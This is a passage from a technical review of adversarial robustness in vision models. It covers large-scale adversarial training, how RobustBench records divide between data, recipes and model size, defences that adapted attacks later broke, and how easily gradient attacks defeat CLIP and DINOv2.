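Suppose a batch has three captions and τ is 0.05. A picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the others, which makes p about 0.96. If an attack lowers the similarity with its own caption to 0.15 and raises one of the others to 0.25, p drops to about 0.11, and the loss for this picture rises from 0.04 to 2.2. Training then moves the vector of the attacked picture back towards the dog caption.

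The choice of text encoder hardly matters. ViT-L/16 reached 62.2% robust accuracy with the small and medium text encoders, and 62.3% with the largest.

### Scaling the model and the data together

The group then scaled up the model, the dataset and the length of training. Besides ImageNet, they used ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times as large, and two sets of captioned web images, LAION-400M and DataComp-1B. DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion images, which its creators selected from 12.8 billion. Every model in the table ended its training on 38.4 million full-size images, counting repeats. Robust accuracy is again measured under PGD-20 at ε = 4/255.

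| Model | Data added to ImageNet | Images in first stage, with repeats | Listed compute (10^19 operations) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
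| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, a larger model soon stops helping. ViT-H took more than three times the compute of ViT-L and gained 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 2.2 points. The group concluded that larger models need larger datasets. Similarly, under the CIFAR-10 scaling law, model and dataset size should grow together.

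That second comparison isn't quite controlled, because ViT-H trained on 84-pixel images and ViT-L on 112-pixel ones. The smaller images probably put ViT-H at a disadvantage, since it splits each one into only 36 patches. ViT-B also had 36 patches per image in the 96-pixel test, and its robust accuracy was 2.6 points lower there than at 112 pixels. ViT-H also trained against two attack steps instead of one, but the extra step had made almost no difference to ViT-B.

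More varied data helps even without longer training. Adding ImageNet-21K raised ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points with the same compute, and tripling the length of the first stage then added another 2.2 points. On ImageNet alone, longer training had brought diminishing gains for the same model. A first stage of 256 million images repeats each ImageNet picture about 200 times, whereas the largest run repeats each DataComp-1B picture about four times.

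The group saw no sign of saturation, and the table supports them. Moving ViT-L from ImageNet-21K to LAION-400M added 3.9 points for 2.6 times the compute. Then moving to ViT-H on DataComp-1B added 6.0 points for 4.4 times the compute. Both steps gained a little over 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. But the second step changes the model, the amount of data and its quality at once, and DataComp-1B is known to be better than LAION-400M for training CLIP-style models. Without a run of ViT-L on DataComp-1B or ViT-H on LAION-400M, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

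The best architecture also changed with scale. Trained with the same procedure on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points (54.2% against 52.5%). With LAION-400M, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points (62.2% against 58.5%). The ranking of designs at ImageNet scale therefore does not reliably predict the ranking at web scale.

### Is the curve steeper than on CIFAR-10?

Robust accuracy rises by 15.7 points from the first row of the table to the last, while compute grows about 77-fold. That is roughly 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. The CIFAR-10 formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts only about 3 points per tenfold increase near 10^21 FLOPs.

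The two studies seem to count compute differently. AdvXL's figures match a count that leaves out backward passes and treats a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. ViT-B/16 needs about 17.6 billion such operations for a 224-pixel image and about a quarter as many for a 112-pixel one. Each attacked image needs one forward pass per attack step and one more for the weight update, which makes two passes in the first stage and four in the second. This gives a total of about 5 × 10^18 for the first row, which matches the listed figure.

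Bartoldson and colleagues include backward passes and count multiplications and additions separately. By their method, the first run in the table took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs and the last about 1.7 × 10^21. These figures are all between four and five times higher than the table's, so the ratio between the runs barely changes. Over the same range, the CIFAR-10 formula predicts a rise from about 67.5% to 73.9% with the best images the researchers had, or 3.4 points per tenfold increase in compute. The counting method therefore doesn't explain the difference.

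Other differences between the studies might explain why robustness improves more with scale on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. AdvXL's perturbation budget is half as large as the CIFAR-10 study's, and ImageNet has a thousand classes instead of ten. The ImageNet runs also start from a lower accuracy, which leaves more room for improvement. The gap is smaller when measured by the share of errors that each tenfold increase in scale removes, which is about 19% on ImageNet and about 11% on CIFAR-10.

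The most important difference is probably in the data. AdvXL's first run was severely short of images, and the later runs eased the shortage with new photographs. The CIFAR-10 formula describes networks trained on at least 5 million generated images of fixed quality. Robustness on CIFAR-10 had also risen steeply before that point, when researchers first added generated images. ImageNet may be at an earlier stage of a similar curve. To find out, researchers would need a grid of ImageNet runs that vary one quantity at a time. AdvXL's eight runs are too few to fit a scaling law with a ceiling.

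### Attacks that the models did not train on

For their final test, the group trained ViT-H/14 and the larger ViT-g/14 a little more on 336-pixel images, then ran AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet test images. Both models had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but the test also included ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2 and ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all pixel values, so a budget of 75 lets an attacker change 75 values from 0 to 1. The table compares the two models with the best earlier ones.

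| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | ℓ1, ε = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 197M | 78.9% | 59.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem, tested at 224 pixels | 198M | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| Same model, tested at 320 pixels | 198M | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-H/14 (AdvXL) | 632M | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
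| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 1,013M | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

ViT-g/14 beat the previous best results by 11.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks, 14.2 under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1. It trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, so the larger gains on the other two suggest that it learned something more general than how to resist ℓ∞ perturbations.

Image size explains some of this robustness, though, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets stay the same when an image has more pixels. Testing the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels instead of 224, with no further training, added 9.2 points under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1. The 320-pixel result is therefore the fairest baseline for AdvXL's models, and the gains of 14.2 and 12.9 points are already measured against it.

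There is less evidence that scale itself helps against unfamiliar attacks. AdvXL's smaller models have no published ℓ1 or ℓ2 results, and going from ViT-H to ViT-g added less than a point under either norm. Among the models with a convolutional stem, ConvNeXt-B did slightly better than ConvNeXt-L at 224 pixels (49.4% against 47.0% under ℓ2), but the smaller model had also trained on 2.5 times as many images.

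The table lists ViT-H/14 at 632 million parameters, the figure given in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), which builds on the same two AdvXL models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* lists 304 million, which is the size of ViT-L. Correcting the count raises the estimated gain under ℓ∞ from ViT-H to ViT-g from about 0.7 to about 1.8 points per doubling in size. Both estimates are rough, since the total gain of 1.2 points is 60 of the 5,000 test images.

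The group calculates that training ViT-g took about 12 times the compute of the previous record model. They estimate that training on all 5.12 billion images at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times more than that. They have released the weights of both large models, which later groups have used as ready-made robust encoders.

### Generated images at ImageNet scale

Generated images can apparently do as well as web photographs. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, scaled up both the model and the amount of synthetic data on ImageNet and reached 71.54% under AutoAttack. That is half a point above AdvXL's ViT-g, too small a difference to show that either source of data is better. The result is still a large change from 2021, when generated images hardly helped Gowal and colleagues' ResNet-50.

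In the larger runs, Wu and colleagues also saw the training loss oscillate, which led to adversarial overfitting, and they had to change the training strategy to control it. On CIFAR-10, half a million extra images had eliminated robust overfitting. The ImageNet result suggests that a large number of images doesn't always prevent it, and that unstable training can bring it back.

Synthetic data may also make a model look more robust than it is. *Rethinking RobustBench*, by Pan, Tang and colleagues, investigates whether large synthetic training sets resemble the benchmark's test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores. The paper is about leaderboard models in general, but the same concern would apply to any ImageNet model whose score depends on training with generated images.

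### Training CLIP on attacked images from the start

AdvXL's models finish their training on ImageNet, so their accuracy there partly reflects training on the same thousand classes. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) skipped that step. They trained a CLIP-style model on attacked DataComp-1B images from the start and tested it by zero-shot classification, which compares an image's vector with the vectors of class names. Researchers usually make CLIP robust by taking an ordinary CLIP model and briefly fine-tuning it on attacked ImageNet images.

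Their model, ΔCLIP, has a ViT-H/14 image encoder and a frozen text encoder, as in AdvXL. Half of its training captions were the original web text and half were written by a model. Training had three stages:

- 5.12 billion images at 112 pixels, with two-step attacks at ε = 4/255.
- 512 million images at 224 pixels, with three-step attacks at the same ε.
- 128 million images at 336 pixels, with four-step attacks at ε = 8/255.

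The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips. By Bartoldson and colleagues' counting method, the image encoder alone used roughly 5.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, about three times as much as AdvXL's ViT-H.

ΔCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255. The attack combined two 100-step versions of PGD from AutoAttack and was run on 1,000 images. OpenAI's original CLIP scored 76.6% on clean images and 0% under attack, and the best fine-tuned CLIP model scored 74.9% and 42.5%. Under attack, ΔCLIP was about as accurate as the best ImageNet-trained models before AdvXL, although their test was slightly harder.

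ΔCLIP's advantage was much larger on datasets other than ImageNet. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, its accuracy under attack was 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for the best fine-tuned model. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, the figures were 42.9% and 13.1%. Wang and colleagues think that a short fine-tuning on ImageNet makes a model overfit to it. The exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, where ΔCLIP scored 5.0% under attack, below the 10% expected from guessing. Its clean accuracy there was also low, at 37.8%, perhaps because web data contains few labelled satellite images.

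These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining, because ΔCLIP is about twice the size of the fine-tuned models and uses larger images. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a closer comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They compared encoders inside LLaVA, a system in which a language model uses an image encoder's output to describe the image or answer questions about it. One encoder was a ViT-L/14 given AdvXL's adversarial pretraining on web images but not the ImageNet stage. Another was FARE, an ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 with adversarial fine-tuning, which they retrained at 336 pixels to make the comparison fair.

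The table shows results under a strong attack on the whole system at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, and higher is better.

| Image encoder | Adversarial training | Average CIDEr, two captioning datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 7.3 |
| ViT-L/14 (FARE) | Fine-tuning of ordinary CLIP | 13.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | Web images, then ImageNet | 32.9 |
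| ViT-g/14 | Web images, then ImageNet | 34.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | Web images only | 41.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | Web images only | 44.2 |

With the architecture held fixed, adversarial pretraining on web images more than tripled the score of the fine-tuned CLIP. Increasing model size helped much less, adding 2.7 points from ViT-L to ViT-H and 1.5 from ViT-H to ViT-g. The ImageNet stage, which AdvXL needs for its record on ImageNet, lowered ViT-H's score by about 11 points. It also lowered captioning scores on clean images, so the model had probably lost some of the link between images and language it had learned from captions. An ImageNet classification leaderboard can therefore rank encoders in the wrong order for other uses.

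As of late 2026, no one appears to have done a larger adversarial training run on images. Malik and colleagues still relied on AdvXL's models for their large robust encoders. By 2023, developers had already used standard training to scale vision transformers to 22 billion parameters, about 22 times the size of ViT-g/14.

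## How much of the progress on leaderboards came from scale?

On CIFAR-10, about half of the progress came from data and very little from larger networks. Between 2017 and 2024, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench rose by almost 30 percentage points. By a rough estimate, 13 to 16 of those points came from more and better training images and longer training on them, about 13 from better recipes, and 1 to 4 from larger networks. On the ImageNet leaderboard, where almost every model trains on the same images, recipes and architectures account for most of the gain.

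### The current records

The leaderboards have fallen behind the research. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The table compares each ℓ∞ leaderboard's top model with the best published result missing from it.

| Dataset and ε | Top of the leaderboard | Robust accuracy | Best result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 74.97% (ViT-L/2) |
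| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.07% (ViT-L/2) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 59.68% | 71.54% (trained with synthetic data) |

The ImageNet gap is by far the largest because that leaderboard lacks the biggest training runs, including the 71.0% model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

### The CIFAR-10 record by year

AutoAttack dates from 2020, but RobustBench has also run it on older models, so the figures below all come from the same test. Only the two vision-transformer and WideResNet records from 2024 and 2025 took more than 10^21 FLOPs.

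| Year | Source | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 | Training FLOPs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 (46M) | None | Unknown | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 (46M) | None | Unknown | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 (36M) | 500,000 photographs | Unknown | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 (267M) | 500,000 photographs | Unknown | 65.87% |
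| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 (267M) | 500,000 photographs | Unknown | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 (267M) | 50 million generated | 2.1 × 10^20 | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 (366M) | 300 million generated | 1.4 × 10^21 | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 (302M) | 50 million generated | 2.1 × 10^21 | 74.97% |

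The FLOP counts are estimates. Wu and colleagues list 38.81 billion operations for one forward pass of WideResNet-70-16, counting a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. We doubled that figure, then multiplied it by 27 passes per training step and 100 million images to get 2.1 × 10^20 FLOPs. They give no figure for ViT-L/2, so we scaled up the FLOPs for ViT-B/2 by parameter count. At their reported speed, the ViT-L/2 run would have taken about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256 cluster.

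The table omits one small step in 2023, when a redesigned WideResNet-70-16 reached 71.07% with the same number of generated images.

### Pairs that differ in one thing

Most new records changed several things at once, so the best evidence on scale comes from pairs of lower-ranked entries. Each row of the next table compares two WideResNets of different sizes from the same paper, trained with the same number of added images. The robust accuracies are from RobustBench, for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255.

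| Added images | Networks | Increase in parameters | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34-10 and 34-20 | 4 times | 57.30% and 58.09% | 0.8 |
| None | 34-10 and 34-20 | 4 times | 56.94% and 57.71% | 0.8 |
| None | 34-10 and 70-16 | 6 times | 56.26% and 57.61% | 1.4 |
| 500,000 photographs | 28-10 and 70-16 | 7 times | 62.76% and 65.87% | 3.1 |
| 1 million generated | 28-10 and 70-16 | 7 times | 60.73% and 64.20% | 3.5 |
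| 1 million generated | 28-10 and 70-16 | 7 times | 61.04% and 63.35% | 2.3 |
| 100 million generated | 28-10 and 70-16 | 7 times | 63.38% and 66.10% | 2.7 |

Doubling the parameters adds about half a point of robust accuracy without extra images and about one point with them. The same pattern holds on CIFAR-100, where going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million generated images raised robust accuracy on RobustBench from 38.77% to 42.66%.

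Gowal and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of training with and without extra data. Adding 500,000 photographs raised the robust accuracy of their WideResNet-70-16 by 8.7 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, extra data raised the same architecture's robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%.

WideResNet-34-10 models trained only on CIFAR-10's own images show the effect of changing the training recipe while network size stays fixed. Their robust accuracy rose from 44.04% with Mądry and colleagues' recipe to 56.17% in 2020, with a method that perturbs the weights as well as the images, and to 58.04% in 2022. Recipes alone therefore added 14 points, 12 of them by 2020. Larger networks have done little better, since the best entry of any size without added images reaches 58.09%.

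No two leaderboard entries isolate the effect of the number of generated images, their quality or the length of training. Wang and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 entries don't isolate network size either, because the smaller network was trained on 20 million generated images and the larger one on 50 million. The leaderboard's column for extra data leaves out generated images, so the record model is listed as having no extra data despite its 300 million generated images.

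### Dividing up the gain

These pairs allow a rough division of the 29.7 points between Mądry and colleagues' model and the 2024 record:

1. Better recipes for WideResNet-34-10 added 12.1 points by 2020.
2. Moving to Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, still without extra images, added 1.0.
3. Adding 500,000 photographs contributed 8.7.
4. Rebuffi and colleagues' augmentation and weight averaging added 0.7.
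5. Replacing the photographs with 50 million generated images, and training for longer, added 4.1.
6. The 2024 record added 3.0. The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues assigns only about 0.3 of this to the larger network, which leaves 2.7 for the images.

The gain from each step depends on the order of the steps, because larger networks gain more from extra images. If the images are added first, accuracy rises from 56.17% to 62.76%, the figure for WideResNet-28-10, and the larger network then adds 3.1 points instead of 1.0.

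| Source of the gain | Larger network first | Photographs first |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 12.8 points | 12.8 points |
| Network size | 1.3 points | 3.5 points |
| Images and longer training | 15.5 points | 13.4 points |

In either order, size and data together account for 57% of the gain. That share slightly overstates the effect of scale, since the data row also includes the benefit of better image generators. But a new recipe may use more compute per image, and the whole improvement would still be counted under the recipe. Step 2 also compares two groups' recipes, so its 1.0 point isn't purely an effect of size.

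### ImageNet has a different mix

Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard as using no additional training data. The amount of training data was therefore nearly constant, but the record robust accuracy rose from 29.22% for a ResNet-50 in 2019 to 59.68% for Swin-L.

Much of that rise came without larger networks. In the list kept by Croce and colleagues, Mo and colleagues' Swin-B scores 38.30%, and Liu and colleagues' Swin-B, from a year later, scores 17.9 points higher with the same architecture, at 56.16%. Switching from Swin-B to Swin-L, which has a little over twice as many parameters, added 3.4 points for Liu and colleagues, and 2.3 and 3.8 points for two other groups.

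The runs with a billion web images beat this leaderboard's ImageNet record by more than 11 points. This suggests that scale appears to matter little on the leaderboard only because its entrants had not scaled their data.

### MeanSparse

Some entries improve on a record without training a larger network or adding data. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, takes a robust model that is already trained and inserts an extra operation before its activation functions. If a feature's value is within a certain number of standard deviations of its mean over the training data, the operation replaces the value with the mean. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

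Suppose a feature has a mean of 2.0 and the operation replaces every value within 0.2 of that mean with 2.0. An attack that moves the feature from 1.9 to 2.1 then has no effect, because the network receives 2.0 both times.

The flattening also masks the gradient, which is zero inside the flat range. An adapted attack can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but computes gradients as if the flattening left every value unchanged.

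The table shows accuracy before MeanSparse is added, accuracy with it under AutoAttack, and accuracy with it under the strongest known attack. The AutoAttack figures come from RobustBench and Bunzel.

| Leaderboard and model | Original | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
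| CIFAR-10 ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet ℓ∞, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The adapted attacks remove the whole gain, and every model is slightly less robust than it was before. One reason may be that crossing an edge of the flat range can enlarge a change to a feature. In the example above, moving the feature from 2.1 to 2.3 changes what the network receives from 2.0 to 2.3, so a shift of 0.2 becomes a shift of 0.3.

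RobustBench now ranks these models by their accuracy under the strongest known attack, which puts MeanSparse second on CIFAR-10. Bunzel ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack alone and still lists MeanSparse first on all four leaderboards.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made a far larger claim. Its classifier takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. The combining rule limits how much any single prediction can affect the result, so an attacker should have to fool many of them at once.

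"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and about 78% and 51% after adding a little of it. This would have matched or beaten the records with 100 to 1,000 times less compute. Under the scaling formula for WideResNets, even a tenfold reduction in compute at that accuracy would be remarkable.

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr re-evaluated the defence later that year and found that its randomness and its combining rule were masking the gradients. Attacks adapted to the defence cut its accuracy to under 15% on both datasets. The compute comparison therefore fails, since the low-compute model was not as robust as the high-compute ones.

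RobustBench's rules would have kept this defence off the leaderboard because it uses randomness. MeanSparse is deterministic and has usable gradients most of the time, so it qualified.

### Reading a trend from a leaderboard

Overestimates like these can change the apparent effect of scale. A 2021 entry added a component based on differential equations to Rebuffi and colleagues' network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Perturbations computed on the original network lowered the new one's accuracy to 64.20%, below the original's 66.56%. In a chart of AutoAttack scores, 71.28% would be the record for 2021, and the models trained two years later on 50 million generated images would seem to be no improvement.

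Small errors also matter, because small gains can correspond to large differences in compute. MeanSparse appeared to add 1.6 points to the 2024 record. Under the scaling formula, a gain that size at that level would take four to five times the training compute.

It is safest to base the trend line on the best known accuracy and to doubt the result for any modified version of an existing model until someone has attacked that version directly. Even then, the figures are upper bounds, which are tighter for models that have been attacked more. The accuracies of the main record-setting WideResNets are less likely to be overstated, because these are ordinary networks with nothing added to obstruct the gradient.

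### The price in clean accuracy

Bunzel took the ten most robust models on each leaderboard and compared their clean accuracy with ordinary models that used no extra data.

| Leaderboard | Mean clean accuracy of the ten | Below the median ordinary model | Below the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.65% | 5.1 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 93.80% | 4.9 points | 5.7 points |
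| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 74.87% | 15.1 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 77.94% | 4.6 points | 13.1 points |

The "median ordinary model" here is better than a typical ordinary model, because it is the median of a public list of classification results, and researchers mostly submit strong models to such lists. On CIFAR, the list has only 20 to 22 entries.

Robust networks become more accurate on clean images as they get larger, but so do ordinary networks, so the gap between them can shrink, stay the same or widen. In the four CIFAR-10 pairs above with added images, going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 raised clean accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points. On clean ImageNet images, Debenedetti and colleagues' smallest robust XCiT is 8.0 points below its ordinary counterpart, and their largest is 8.9 points below. The gap does shrink for ConvNeXt. Singh and colleagues' robust models gain 4.3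 points from the smallest to the largest, while ordinary ConvNeXts gain about 2, although the robust models also differ in training length.

Data, longer training and tuning have contributed more than model size. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 has 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.45% on CIFAR-100. This narrows the gaps with the median ordinary model to 2.9 and 7.6 points, but size explains little of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, moving from ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 added 0.4 points of clean accuracy, and training five times as long added another 1.0. For ViT-B/2, lowering the weight on the TRADES penalty from 5 to 2 added 1.8 points, and robust accuracy rose slightly, from 70.98% to 71.22%.

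The largest model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* has 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.5% for the median ordinary model on Bunzel's list. But it was trained on more than a billion web images, and the best ordinary model on the list reaches 91.0%.

Combining two existing models can also recover clean accuracy without further training. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, blends the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, it has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the top model. Its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher, and its robust accuracy is less than 1 point lower. Unlike MeanSparse's original score, the robust figure comes from an attack adapted to the method.

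## How fragile are CLIP and other large pretrained encoders?

CLIP and similar encoders have almost no robust accuracy unless they are trained on attacked images. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 classifies 74.9% of ImageNet's test images correctly, but 0.0% after an attack at ℓ∞ ε = 2/255, half the usual budget for that dataset. The accuracy of larger encoders collapses at similar budgets, and systems that use such an encoder to describe images or answer questions about them are vulnerable too.

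### From a similarity score to an attack

A zero-shot classifier has no output layer of its own. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP's text encoder turns each prompt into a vector t_k. The image encoder φ turns the picture x into a vector of the same length. As Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues set out in *Robust CLIP* (2024), the score for class k is the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

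$$s_k(x) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot t_k}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|t_k\|},$$

and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

The prompts stay the same for every picture, so the vectors t_k are constants. What remains is a network that takes in pixels and returns a list of scores, just like a supervised classifier. Write û for the image vector and t̂_k for the text vectors, all scaled to length 1. The correct class y then leads class k by

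$$m(x) = \hat u(x)\cdot(\hat t_y - \hat t_k).$$

PGD backpropagates through the image encoder to get the gradient of the lead, m, with respect to every pixel value, then changes the pixels to shrink m. The attacker doesn't need to change any text.

Fort, in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, ran such an attack in January 2021, a week after OpenAI presented CLIP. The test images came from CIFAR-10, where CLIP scored 87.37% without any training on the dataset. To turn an airplane into a frog, the attack works as follows:

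1. Encode the ten class names and the picture, and convert the ten similarities into probabilities.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for "frog", which is high while CLIP gives that class a low probability.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss for each pixel value and take a small step that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat until CLIP gives "frog" a probability above 90%, which typically took fewer than 100 steps.

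Small changes in similarity are enough to change CLIP's prediction. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.27 to "airplane" and 0.20 to "frog". CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before converting them into probabilities, so "airplane" is about 1,100 times as probable as "frog". If an attack lowers the first similarity to 0.22 and raises the second to 0.25, "frog" becomes about 20 times as probable as "airplane".

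Rewording the prompts doesn't undo the attack. When Fort replaced the class names afterwards, CLIP gave the label "toad" to the picture it had labelled "frog". An airplane altered to match "deer" also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though such long descriptions worked less reliably. This is probably because the text encoder gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings, so moving an image vector towards one phrase moves it towards the others. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) targets the meaning more directly by computing its attacks from many descriptions of a class, written by another model, instead of one fixed prompt.

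Making the clean image easier to classify doesn't help either. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted a handwritten label with the correct class name onto each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and CLIP classified all of them correctly. Small perturbations still flipped the answer easily in the examples Fort tried. Attacks that could only change pixels inside the label often failed, possibly because the label covers so little of the picture. Both posts show that attacks on CLIP are easy to find, but neither shows how often they succeed, because neither gives a robust accuracy at a stated ε.

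### Attacks without a target class

An attacker can also ignore the classes and push the image vector away from where it started:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\, \phi(x)\big).$$

This similarity is at its maximum of 1 when δ = 0, and its gradient there is zero, so the attack has to start from a small random perturbation. The attack needs no labels, prompts or text encoder, so it can be used against an encoder such as DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and against systems whose other parts the attacker doesn't know.

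An attack that only tries to move the embedding can move it a long way and still leave it closest to the right class. An attack aimed at a class uses the whole allowed perturbation to change the answer. Robust accuracy should therefore be measured with an attack on the task itself, since an attack on the embedding alone may make a model look more robust than it is.

### What remains of CLIP's accuracy

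Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CLIP ViT-L/14 with AutoAttack's two improved versions of PGD, using 100 steps each. The average in the table covers 13 datasets and excludes ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
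| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| STL-10 (ten classes of everyday objects) | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of 13 datasets | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even STL-10, which CLIP classifies almost perfectly, drops to zero. Supervised classifiers with standard training do no better at these budgets.

Smaller perturbations also sharply reduce accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 lowered ordinary CLIP's average accuracy from 70.3% to 4.0%. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, that budget changes each pixel value by only about a third of a step on the 0–255 scale.

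*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes an earlier study in which ℓ∞ perturbations of ε = 1/255 gave an attacker full control over the captions generated by OpenFlamingo, a system that uses CLIP to process images.

### Why robustness to sketches does not carry over

CLIP is known for coping well with unusual pictures, such as sketches and renditions, but these measure average-case performance because nobody chose them to make CLIP fail. In the table above, CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, but its accuracy under attack is still zero.

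The training data probably explains both results. Web images include drawings, paintings and toys with captions that name the object, so CLIP learns to place a sketch of a dog near the word "dog". The same data contains no attacked images, and *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) attributes CLIP's vulnerability to their absence.

Measurements on DINOv2 show that ordinary image changes and attacks affect it differently. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) used the smallest DINOv2 model to classify photographs from PascalVOC, a dataset of everyday objects, and recorded how similar each changed picture's vector was to the original's.

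| Change to the picture | Similarity to original vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 94.89% |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 94.63% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 0.94 | 94.36% |
| Blur | 0.88 | 94.50% |
| Rotation | 0.57 | 82.57% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ ε = 3/255 | 0.2 | 0.0% |

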